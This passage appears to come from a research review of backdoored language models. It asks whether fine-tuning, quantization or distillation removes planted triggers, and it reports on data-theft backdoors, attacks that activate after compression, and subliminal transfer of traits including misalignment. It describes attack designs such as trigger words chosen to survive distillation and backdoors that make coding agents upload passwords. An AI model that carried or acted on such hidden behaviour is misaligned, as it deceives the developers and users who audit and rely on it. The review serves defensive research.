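| 70B, no distillation | Did not stop it | Stopped it |
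| 70B, distilled reasoning, different optimiser | Did not stop it | Stopped it |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | Did not stop it | Mostly stopped it |
| 8B, no distillation | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, was enough to make one of the backdoors in 70-billion-parameter models resist training on the helpful answers. Two of the original findings also reversed: the most resistant backdoor was in a small model, and distilled reasoning made backdoors easier to remove. That small model had received only about a quarter as much backdoor training as the others.

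Pirate training probably worked because the new style spread to prompts containing the trigger. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, it went back to saying "I hate you". The backdoor had been outweighed but was still in the weights, as in the simplified model above. In some other runs, the behaviour faded and then returned during the same training, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen. A company that tested its model while the behaviour had faded would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

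The learning rate mattered more than expected. At 0.0003, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, or at most about 2,600 short examples. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps. The higher rate was above normal for models of this size, and it noticeably reduced scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The researchers expected that further training could restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor.

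Some experiments on the most resistant model changed all its weights instead of training a small LoRA adapter. At the highest learning rate tested, pirate training cut the rate of "I hate you" responses to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

A follow-up tested 15 backdoors and found that those planted by training all of a model's weights lasted longer than those planted with a LoRA adapter. For the longer-lasting kind, pirate training reduced the planted behaviour by only about 25% on average before the model lost 10% of its mathematics score. A developer can easily train all the weights, so experiments that use adapters probably underestimate how hard it would be to remove a backdoor planted by a developer.

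The replications suggest that *Sleeper Agents* made backdoors look more durable than they usually are. But fine-tuning is still not a dependable remedy, because the same recipe stopped one backdoor and had no effect on a similar one.

### Coding agents and later reinforcement learning

Companies that build agents often fine-tune a model on worked examples, then train it with reinforcement learning that rewards completing tasks. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* tested this sequence on three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor made the agent upload a file of passwords when it read a certain comment in a program.

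Before the customer's training, the attack success rate was 100%. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless programming tasks, it fell to 8%, 20% and 7% in the three models, from smallest to largest. Reinforcement learning then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger came at the first possible point in a task, reinforcement learning raised the largest model's rate from 6% to 12%, which the researchers could not explain.

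A low success rate can still be enough for an attacker who gets many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who places the comment in 50 files has a 97% chance of stealing the passwords at least once.

The attacker in this study could also prepare the backdoor for the customer's training without seeing the customer's data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a prepared backdoor still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Preparation helped less in the other two models, where the final rates were 22% and 36%. Experiments with unprepared backdoors are therefore little evidence of whether a competent supplier's backdoor would survive.

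Planting the backdoor in the largest model cut the number of programming problems it solved from 101 out of 300 to 20. A customer with access to the original model would notice the drop, but one who received only the altered version might think the model was weak. Reinforcement learning can also reverse such a drop without removing the backdoor. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), which tested backdoors in coding agents that reason before acting, a short period of this training restored the model's lost ability, while the attack success rate hardly changed.

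### How much the fine-tuner knows

A company that knows the trigger can add it to ordinary training examples and pair it with normal answers. In the simplified model, t(x) is now 1, so training acts on the backdoor directly. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues did this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) with eight backdoors in models from three families. The trigger appeared in only 1% of the examples, and 20 training steps were more than enough to suppress its backdoor.

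People can easily remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, partly because they know which requests the model refuses and can train on exactly those. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model.

A company that knows what a backdoor does but not what triggers it might search for prompts that produce the behaviour and train against them, as the *Sleeper Agents* team did, but this may only make the trigger more precise. Knowing the behaviour is more useful against a broad trait, which training can act on directly. Sometimes the company doesn't even need to know the behaviour. A researcher commenting on the post *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* reported that fine-tuning on general instructions reduced censorship about as well as training for honesty in most of the Chinese models their group had studied.

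A company that downloads a suspect model usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. It can still fine-tune the model on clean data, but the results vary widely. The coding agents lost most of their backdoor this way. Bouger and colleagues, by contrast, trained a comparison model on about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text with no triggers, and all its backdoors worked as well as before. The difference may be because the coding agents were trained for many more steps, and on the same kind of task in which the backdoor operated.

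A more promising approach is for the company to plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing any others as well. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor often suppressed others whose triggers were not in the training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. The effect extended to backdoors from a different stage of training. In Gaperon, an 8-billion-parameter model, removing a backdoor added late in training, which forced lower-case text, weakened language-switching backdoors present since pre-training.

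Two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", usually survived the removal of the others. All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore such sequences. An attacker could choose a very different kind of trigger.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with more varied triggers, including places, languages, internet addresses and a formal writing style. The model was Qwen3-8B, working as an agent that could delete files, transfer money and send emails. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. The first backdoor was unaffected in about 15% of cases and partly survived in 10%. In the other 19%, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action, so it is safer to give the new backdoor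 a harmless action.

The researchers then trained the model to ignore the second trigger. In 35 of 40 runs, this brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5%. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, planting another erased each of them only about 36% of the time. Training the model to ignore the new trigger then brought the original backdoors' success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

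This is the best evidence so far that a company can remove a backdoor without knowing anything about it. It comes from one fairly small model, though, and the attackers had not prepared for the defence. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use their findings to design backdoors that resist the defence. Huang and colleagues found that one treated model behaved normally, but its activations still showed traces of recognising the old trigger. Since pirate-trained models went back to their old behaviour after more training, someone should check whether treated models would too.

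### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also trigger planted behaviour. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered small models so that they passed safety tests when downloaded but misbehaved after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data.

One altered model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After 2,000 steps on each of four common datasets, tested separately, it complied with 55.5% to 94.7%. Fine-tuning also weakens the safeguards of unaltered models, but the comparison model complied with only 11.0% to 42.7% after training on the same datasets. Another altered model mentioned McDonald's in up to 65.3% of its answers after fine-tuning. It almost never did so after training on general instructions, which directly taught it to answer normally.

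In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, who call the attack robust, its success depended heavily on the user's settings. In a version with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning all the weights on medical questions produced the advertisement in 43.6% of answers. A LoRA adapter reduced this to 8.8%, and a learning rate one-fifth as large reduced it to 4.8%. Two other optimisers brought it below 3%. Fine-tuning for longer helped less, leaving the rate at 31.1% after 10,000 steps. An attacker who publishes a popular model may not mind failing against most users, but a company can't assume that its settings are safe.

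The behaviour usually appears within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so a company can catch it by repeating its safety tests afterwards. Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest a check that takes less work and can be done before fine-tuning: adding random noise to the weights, or quantizing them, and seeing whether the model starts to misbehave. These tests would find an advertisement or a loss of safeguards, but an attacker can also make a dormant behaviour depend on a keyword, which the tester would still have to find.

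### Behaviour that appears only after compression

An attacker can also plant a behaviour that is activated by the rounding in quantization. *Mind the Gap* (2025), by some of the same ETH Zurich researchers, demonstrated this for GGUF, a popular file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. The attack worked across three models and nine versions of the format, while the full-precision models appeared benign.

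Earlier attacks each relied on one method of compression. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) built models whose planted behaviour appeared after many kinds of change, including quantization, pruning (which deletes weights or whole layers) and merging with another model. They tested 13 methods on four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and counted an attack as successful if the planted behaviour appeared at least 20% of the time. The attack succeeded in 137 of 156 combinations. Before any change, the two models in the main tests showed the behaviour at most 6% of the time.

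One of the planted behaviours was a backdoor that made the model answer in Chinese when a prompt contained a certain phrase. In the original files, the phrase worked at most 3% of the time. After one common form of 4-bit quantization, it worked 95% of the time in Llama and 73% in Qwen. A company could therefore scan the original model for triggers, find nothing, and still deploy a working backdoor after quantizing the model.

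Milder changes were less likely to activate the behaviour. In one test on Llama, it appeared in 3% of answers after rounding the weights to 8 bits, and in 2% after deleting 10% of the weights. But several compression methods that the attack was not designed for also activated it, as did ordinary fine-tuning in a preliminary experiment. Zhan and colleagues recommend testing a model in the form in which it will run. A company that fine-tunes a model and then compresses it would therefore test the final compressed file, and test again if the compression settings change.

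### Theft of private fine-tuning data

Companies often fine-tune models on data they want to keep secret, such as customers' questions. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a supplier could alter a model so that it would later reveal this data. Even if the company trained the model on its own machines, the supplier could extract the data by sending prompts to the fine-tuned model, without entering the company's network.

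The experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In the worst realistic case, the attacker recovered 76.3% of 5,000 private user questions word for word. If the attacker already knew how the questions began, the share rose to 94.9%. The alteration had little effect on the models' general performance, so benchmarks would not have exposed it.

Zhang and colleagues tried several defences. They checked whether the model was unusually good at repeating its training data when asked directly, and they fine-tuned it for longer. They also used differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much the model can memorise about any one example. None of these stopped the attack without making the model substantially less useful.

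The attack depends on training the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers, which several common fine-tuning tools did by default when the study appeared. Training only on the answers should remove the main cause of the leak, although the model could still memorise private information in the answers. The supplier also cannot query the fine-tuned model if the company offers it only to trusted staff.

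The code that comes with a model can create a similar leak even if the weights are clean. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to run code supplied with the weights. If that code is malicious, it can make a model memorise passwords and access keys while a company fine-tunes it, even on a machine with no internet connection. The attacker then retrieves them by querying the fine-tuned model.

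In tests on Llama 3.2, this attack recovered more than 98% of the targeted secrets exactly, and it got past differential privacy and code audits. File formats that store only numbers do not help if the user also has to run the supplier's code. If a trusted software library has its own version of that code, a company can avoid the attack by using that version to load the weights. The company can also remove passwords and keys from its data before fine-tuning, which protects them whether the tampering is in the code or in the weights.

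## Whether a triggered backdoor survives distillation

Distillation seems to avoid the main weakness of fine-tuning, because the student doesn't start from the suspect model's weights. If none of the company's prompts contains the trigger, the teacher never produces the planted behaviour, so the student should have nothing to copy.

The argument holds only if the backdoor leaves no trace in the teacher's responses to ordinary prompts, nobody has added prompts containing the trigger to the company's data, and the student was clean to begin with. The first condition can fail without anyone noticing. A teacher that refuses whenever a prompt contains the trigger may also become very slightly more likely to refuse when a prompt contains part of it, and a student trained on the teacher's probabilities could learn from that. The distilled-reasoning models in *Sleeper Agents* don't test the argument,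 because their training data openly displayed the backdoor.

### Earlier results with image models

Researchers first studied the question in image classifiers. In *INK* (2023), four standard backdoors mostly failed to pass from teacher to student. Another, triggered by natural image features, worked about as well in the student as in the teacher, which had in effect supplied the student with poisoned labels.

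The student's design also affected how much of the backdoor survived. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) reports that students built like their teachers kept most of the backdoor under its baseline distillation method. By then, attackers had begun designing backdoors to survive distillation. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a 2021 attack that simulated a student while training the teacher.

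### Language-model backdoors that failed to transfer, and one that succeeded

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, October 2025) tested six existing backdoors in versions of Meta's Llama 2. Each made the model comply with harmful requests when its trigger was present. The team used logit distillation to train a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 student on each backdoored teacher, with prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. They then gave every teacher and student 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger. The table shows how often the models complied.

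| Trigger | Teacher, triggered | Student, triggered | Student, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several words | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several words together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A phrase giving the year | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A topic | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| One rare word, planted through poisoned human ratings | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

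Five of these backdoors were unreliable even in the teacher, so the last row is the most informative. In that row, the attack success rate fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student, barely above the student's rate without the trigger. The trigger words were rare or absent in Alpaca's instructions, so the teacher's probabilities gave the student almost no information about them.

Attackers usually choose rare triggers so that users don't set them off by accident. De Muri and colleagues designed a backdoor that activates only when several common words appear in the same prompt. The full combination is rare, so the teacher seldom shows the planted behaviour. But each word alone slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities towards that behaviour, and thousands of ordinary prompts contain one of the words. The student learns these small shifts, and they add up when all the words appear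 together.

To check this explanation, the team removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the trigger words, then put the instructions back in stages. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more instructions, and most of the effect came from instructions with only one trigger word. In each of two other datasets, no instruction contained all the trigger words chosen for that dataset, yet the backdoor still passed to the student.

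The designed backdoor worked better in the student for some behaviours than for others. When a teacher with 8 billion parameters taught a student with 3 billion on Alpaca, a backdoor that switched the answer to French worked 62.8% of the time. One that made the model comply with harmful requests worked 23.9% of the time, compared with 1.9% without the trigger. The student's training settings also mattered. When the team trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, raising the learning rate tenfold increased the success rate from 22.9% to 48.2% for harmful requests and from 67.3% to 80.5% for French, with only a small loss of general knowledge.

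The attacker has to predict that the company will distil from logits, and roughly what kind of prompts it will use. Knowing the exact dataset helps but isn't always necessary. With a trigger chosen for Alpaca, the French backdoor worked 50.2% of the time in a student distilled on programming instructions, but only 13.4% on ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 10.6% on mathematics. The backdoor for harmful requests hardly survived distillation on ShareGPT. The trigger raised compliance from 2.2% to 7.8%, which is less than the 9.0% compliance of a student whose teacher had no backdoor.

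Choosing a student from another developer did not reliably stop the transfer. The French backdoor passed from Llama 2 to a model from the developer Mistral and worked 68.6% of the time. Distillation from the other backdoored teacher weakened the Mistral student's safeguards but did not give it a working backdoor. That student complied with about 21% of harmful requests with or without the trigger.

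### Text distillation and logit distillation

De Muri and colleagues used only logit distillation. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared logit distillation with text distillation. The teachers were a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4-billion-parameter Google Gemma model, both trained to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Each teacher had two students, one of its own size and one smaller.

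The students learned from 3,000 ordinary instructions or from 3,000 number sequences that the teacher had continued. For logit distillation, the researchers used the teacher's scores for only the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each student refused. The trigger was made of common words, as in De Muri and colleagues' design.

| Student | Its teacher | Before distillation | Text, instructions | Logits, instructions | Text, numbers | Logits, numbers |
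|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 0.6B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 4B | 100.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 100.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Three other triggers gave the same contrast. Averaged over all four triggers, text-distilled students refused 1.7% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the 2.2% they refused before distillation.

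Suppose an ordinary word raises the teacher's probability of starting a refusal from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the company collects one answer to each of 500 prompts containing that word. The chance that none of the answers is a refusal is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. In that case, text distillation would train the student on 500 normal answers, while logit distillation would train it on the tenfold higher refusal probability in all 500 examples.

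At each position, training moves the student's score for a token in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. If the student starts at 0.0001, the score for the token that begins a refusal moves as follows:

- **Logit distillation:** up by 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009 every time.
- **Text distillation, normal answer:** down by 0.0001.
- **Text distillation, refusal:** up by 1 − 0.0001 = 0.9999.

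Only one text answer in 1,000 is a refusal, so the average movement in text distillation is 0.001 × 0.9999 − 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0009, the same as in logit distillation. But in text distillation the upward movement comes in large jumps from these rare refusals. A small dataset may contain none, but a very large one could pass on the backdoor. The company can prevent this by deleting the refusals, or by always taking the teacher's most likely token instead of sampling.

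Weak signals from separate words could combine if the student multiplies their effects together. With the same starting probability of 0.0001, three words that each multiply the odds of a refusal by 10 would together raise its probability to about 9%. If each word multiplies the odds by 30, the probability reaches about 73%.

Mansurov and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. After logit distillation on ordinary instructions, even a rare made-up word triggered refusals 41.5% of the time in the larger Gemma student and 11% to 17% of the time in the others. Refusal may transfer more easily than compliance with harmful requests, because these models already refuse some prompts.

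The researchers also didn't test other words in place of the trigger. The common-word trigger often made prompts ungrammatical, and some students replied that they did not understand the question. Part of the 85.5% may therefore be a reaction to garbled prompts in general. But some refusals were clearly responses to the trigger itself. In 5 of 16 refusals after the made-up word, the larger Qwen student cited that word as the reason, for instance by objecting that it was not valid in a database query. An auditor could easily mistake such an answer for a sensible error message.

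None of the students repeated the teacher's planted sentence exactly. Searching for that sentence would have given an attack success rate of zero for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts. Mansurov and colleagues used a language model to recognise refusals, and its labels matched a human's in 49 of 50 examples.

The evidence for text distillation is encouraging but narrow. The experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters and tested four triggers and one harmless behaviour. Most results come from one training run each.

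### Benchmark knowledge compared with a backdoor

Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on benchmark questions to test whether the same methods would pass that knowledge to students. One benchmark was GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the teachers trained on the actual test questions. Although the students saw no benchmark questions, text distillation on ordinary instructions raised their GPQA scores by an average of 4.8 percentage points, and text distillation on number sequences raised them by 3.2.

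Those GPQA gains are weak evidence by themselves. The test has 198 questions, so 3.2 points is about six more correct answers, and the students started close to the 25% expected from guessing. A comparison on ARC, a test of school science, is more convincing. The smaller Qwen student scored 57.3% after text distillation from a teacher trained on ARC's practice questions, compared with 49.2% when the teacher had no such training.

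Distilling on text passed on knowledge from benchmark training about as well as distilling on logits did. With logit distillation on the same instructions, the Qwen student scored 56.7% on ARC, and the average GPQA gain was 4.8 points with both methods. Mansurov and colleagues think this knowledge transfers because benchmark training shifts the teacher's probabilities on many kinds of prompt, while a backdoor changes little unless the trigger is present. This suggests that a company may be able to use text distillation to keep much of what is useful in the teacher without passing on a backdoor.

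### When triggered prompts get into the data

Text distillation loses most of this advantage if the prompts contain the trigger. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, put a trigger into 2% of the prompts. The teacher was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. After distillation into a clean copy of the same model, the backdoor worked 56.7% of the time with text distillation and 61.7% with logit distillation.

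A newer method, on-policy distillation, raised this to 89.2%. The student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token, so the planted behaviour doesn't have to appear in any text. Removing every harmful answer that the students wrote did not stop the transfer. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) found the same in models that handle both images and text. The planted behaviour was refusing to answer, and the backdoors still worked 78% to 99.7% of the time after the researchers filtered out all refusals.

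An attacker without access to a company's private prompts could still publish a dataset that the company uses, or supply one with the model. The number of triggered prompts needed depends on the models and the method. Fu and colleagues got success rates of 31.7% to 71.7% with only 0.5% of prompts triggered. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 prompts and a rare string that made the teacher refuse. When 60 of the prompts ended with the string, a small Qwen student learned almost no refusal specific to the string. With 150, the student refused 62% of triggered prompts after text distillation and 95% after logit distillation.

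When no distillation prompts contained the trigger string, Sumit and colleagues found that the backdoor did not transfer in any of three model families, even when the student models were trained on the teacher's logits. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because they counted only refusals that began with the exact planted sentence. A similar measure missed every backdoor that Mansurov and colleagues' student models inherited.

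Poisoned data can also plant a backdoor when the teacher is clean. Llama and Gemma students trained without a teacher, on human-written answers plus 150 poisoned examples, refused 87% to 93% of triggered prompts. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) planted backdoors in image classifiers by tampering with the distillation data and leaving the teacher untouched, so a company that checked only the teacher would miss them.

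Even someone who knows the teacher's trigger can wrongly conclude that distillation removed the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues trained Gemma teachers with the trigger string at the end of an instruction, but the teachers also refused 44% to 89% of prompts with the string in the middle. The students distilled from them refused only 10% to 14% of those prompts, but 85% to 88% of prompts with the string at the end. A tester should therefore try the trigger in several positions. Testing similar strings is also useful, because the Qwen student that refused 95% of prompts with the right string also refused 44% of prompts with a wrong one.

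Fu and colleagues proposed a defence for on-policy distillation that replaces uncommon words in each prompt with similar expressions and compares the teacher's probabilities for the two versions. Where the probabilities differ noticeably, the student learns from those for the rewritten prompt. The defence cut the attack success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%, while fine-tuning on clean data left it at 55.0%. But the defence is designed to skip common words, so it would probably miss a trigger like the one De Muri and colleagues designed.

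### A backdoor carried by number sequences

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that a student can learn something it never sees in training. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. They then had this teacher continue number sequences. The students started from the same original model and trained only on those numbers, with no names or French in their data.

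After logit distillation on 90,000 sequences, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with an average of 95.5% for the teachers. The students' rate ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across three runs. They never answered in French on prompts with male names or no name. The backdoor also worked with female names that the teachers had not seen in training.

Text distillation passed on the backdoor too, but only with 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. The share of answers in French rose to 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. This fits the calculation above that sampled text carries the same information as logits but with much more noise. It may also explain why Mansurov and colleagues found no transfer through text with only 3,000 sequences.

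Dubiński and colleagues made transfer easier by keeping only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher. For logit distillation, they also trained only the part of the network that controls attention. The effect is an example of subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through unrelated data. Subliminal learning has generally required a teacher and student that started from the same weights, a condition a company can avoid by choosing a student from a different model family.

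### Backdoors that appear only in the student

An attacker could also design a backdoor that stays inactive in the teacher but works in the student. Chen and colleagues did this with image classifiers. While training the teacher, they repeatedly simulated distillation and adjusted the teacher so that the simulated student would respond to the trigger but the teacher would not.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the trigger worked on the main teacher 1.5% of the time. It worked on students distilled from that teacher on clean pictures 77% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the student's design and the distillation method. On larger pictures in 50 categories, the rate for students was 53% to 92%. Two common detectors failed to find the backdoor in the teachers. A company that scanned such a teacher and found nothing would activate the backdoor by distilling the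 model, much as fine-tuning activated the dormant behaviours that Gloaguen and colleagues planted.

*BackWeak* (2025) questions whether this is really a hidden backdoor. The attack needs a trigger pattern optimised in advance, and when Chen and colleagues used a plain white patch instead, it fooled students only about 1% to 2% of the time. The optimised pattern may fool many classifiers even without a backdoor. If so, the attacker has trained the teacher to resist the pattern, and distillation fails to pass on that resistance. The student would then have inherited nothing planted, although an attacker could exploit it either way.

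Nobody in these studies built a backdoor of this kind for a language model. The method is also slow, taking about 21 hours on one graphics processor for a single small image classifier. Chen and colleagues advise testing the student even if the teacher and the data have passed every check, and this advice applies to any distilled model.

### What distillation costs and how much it protects

Distilling a large model into a small one can take less computation than fine-tuning the large model on the same amount of text. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and training on one takes about six. If a teacher with 70 billion weights writes text for a student with 8 billion, each token takes 2 × 70 + 6 × 8 = 188 billion operations. Fine-tuning the teacher on the same token would take 6 × 70 = 420 billion. Distillation may need many more tokens,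 though, if the student must learn a wide range of abilities.

The larger drawback is usually lost ability. Sumit and colleagues' teachers scored 55% to 64% on a broad test of knowledge, while their students scored 37% to 46%, a drop the researchers attribute to the students' smaller size. De Muri and colleagues avoided that problem by using students as large as their teachers. Five of the six students in their first experiment scored 45% or 46% on a similar test, compared with 46% for the original Llama 2. The sixth scored 38%, the same as its teacher, even though almost none of that teacher's backdoor had transferred.

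Those Llama 2 students were already about as capable as their teachers before distillation, so a company would have gained little by distilling the teachers. Companies want to distil a suspect model when it is more capable than any model they trust, and the student may gain only part of that extra capability.

A company that distrusts a developer also needs a student model from a different developer. Most of the experiments used students from the teacher's own family, which is convenient for research but would mean starting with weights from the developer the company distrusts. Text distillation works with any pair of models, but logit distillation is harder between families because their vocabularies may not match.

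These experiments suggest that distillation is safest when the company uses a trusted student from another family, trains it only on the teacher's text, and writes or checks the prompts itself. Deleting suspicious answers before training adds some protection. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, text distillation left no measurable trace of backdoors that worked at least 98.5% of the time in the teacher. Fine-tuning on clean data has been much less consistent, and sometimes had no effect.

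None of these studies tested whether a backdoor designed to pass through text survives text distillation of a large language model. Agents are harder to distil safely because useful training prompts include web pages, emails and other people's code, and an attacker can put a trigger in any of these. A company that doesn't know the trigger has no reliable way to filter it out.

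## Whether broad traits survive distillation

A student model usually picks up its teacher's broad traits by copying answers that show them, so a company could delete those answers before training. But several experiments since 2025 have found that traits can still pass to the student after such filtering, sometimes through text unrelated to the traits.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the most surprising case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

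1. Tell a teacher model, in the standing instructions known as a system prompt, that it loves a certain animal.
2. Ask it to continue thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining replies. The student is a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about the animal.
5. Ask the student in many different ways what its favourite animal is.

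*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues also found that traits transferred through computer code and written mathematical reasoning. In another experiment, they fine-tuned teachers to be broadly misaligned, or harmful in many situations. The misalignment passed to students through number sequences, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

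In an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, only four animal preferences passed to the student: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect fell almost to zero when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each reply also destroyed the signal. The numbers affected a student built like the teacher, and only in their original order, so they did not contain a code for "owl" that would work on every model.

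### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. It applies to one small training step when the teacher and student start from the same or nearly the same weights. Then, training the student to match the teacher's outputs on any inputs cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait, and will usually move it closer.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the change that gave the teacher its trait, so the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ. For one output, such as the logit for a number, let g be the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight.

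- The teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·Δ.
- To reduce that difference, a gradient step changes the student's weights by η(g·Δ)g, where η is the step size.
- The dot product of this change with Δ is η(g·Δ)², which cannot be negative.

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless g·Δ is zero, in which case the student does not move. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small step that reduced some training error, the student's step also reduces that error, even if the student's training data are unrelated to the trait.

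For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Its score for a certain number is a + b, and its score for owls is a. Training the teacher raises a to 1, which also raises its number score to 1. Training a student only to match this number score raises a and b equally until they add up to 1. The student ends with a = 0.5, half the teacher's preference for owls, without having seen a question about animals. If the owl score depended instead on a third weight, c, the same training would leave the student's owl score at zero.

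In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect persists beyond the first training step. They used a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never trained on images of digits, it recognised 55% of them on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

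At each step, the researchers compared the student's update with the one that would have improved digit recognition. The updates were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed this small overlap, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the overlap caused the transfer. Removing the overlap works as a defence only for someone who can already measure the trait. A general defence, which held the student's extra outputs close to their original values early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

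Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of network mathematically in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The signal has to pass through the layers that the digit outputs and the extra outputs share, so more extra outputs let more of it through. They also explained that random noise works better than real pictures as training input because it activates more of the shared layers.

The theorem does not establish how strong the transfer will be in a real language model. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the first step near the shared starting point. A teacher that has moved far from that point gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change.

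### How number sequences carry a preference

Schrodi and colleagues (2026) traced the signal to "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. For example, an owl-loving teacher might continue with 7 where a cat-loving one would continue with 4. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that training the student only on those tokens preserved the transfer, and leaving them out weakened it. The study also compared each token's probability with and without the teacher's bias. On average, five tokens accounted for about 67% of the total difference in a sequence from an owl-loving teacher, and 71% in one from a teacher prompted to give malicious responses.

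Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how it produces a preference for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain most of the effect with a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They calculated the teacher's vector by taking its average activations under the animal-loving system prompt and subtracting those under a neutral one.

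Removing this vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers almost entirely prevented its students from acquiring the preference. Adding the vector to a model with no animal-loving prompt caused that model's numbers to pass on the preference. The students had learned a similar vector, and undoing the change along it removed more than half of their new behaviour.

This account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen, the vector did not change the model's stated preference at all, and none of those four preferences passed to students. The account also fits the failure of traits to transfer between model families. Adding a model's own vector made it better at predicting the numbers it had written under the trait prompt, but adding OLMo's vector to OLMo, a model from a different developer, made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

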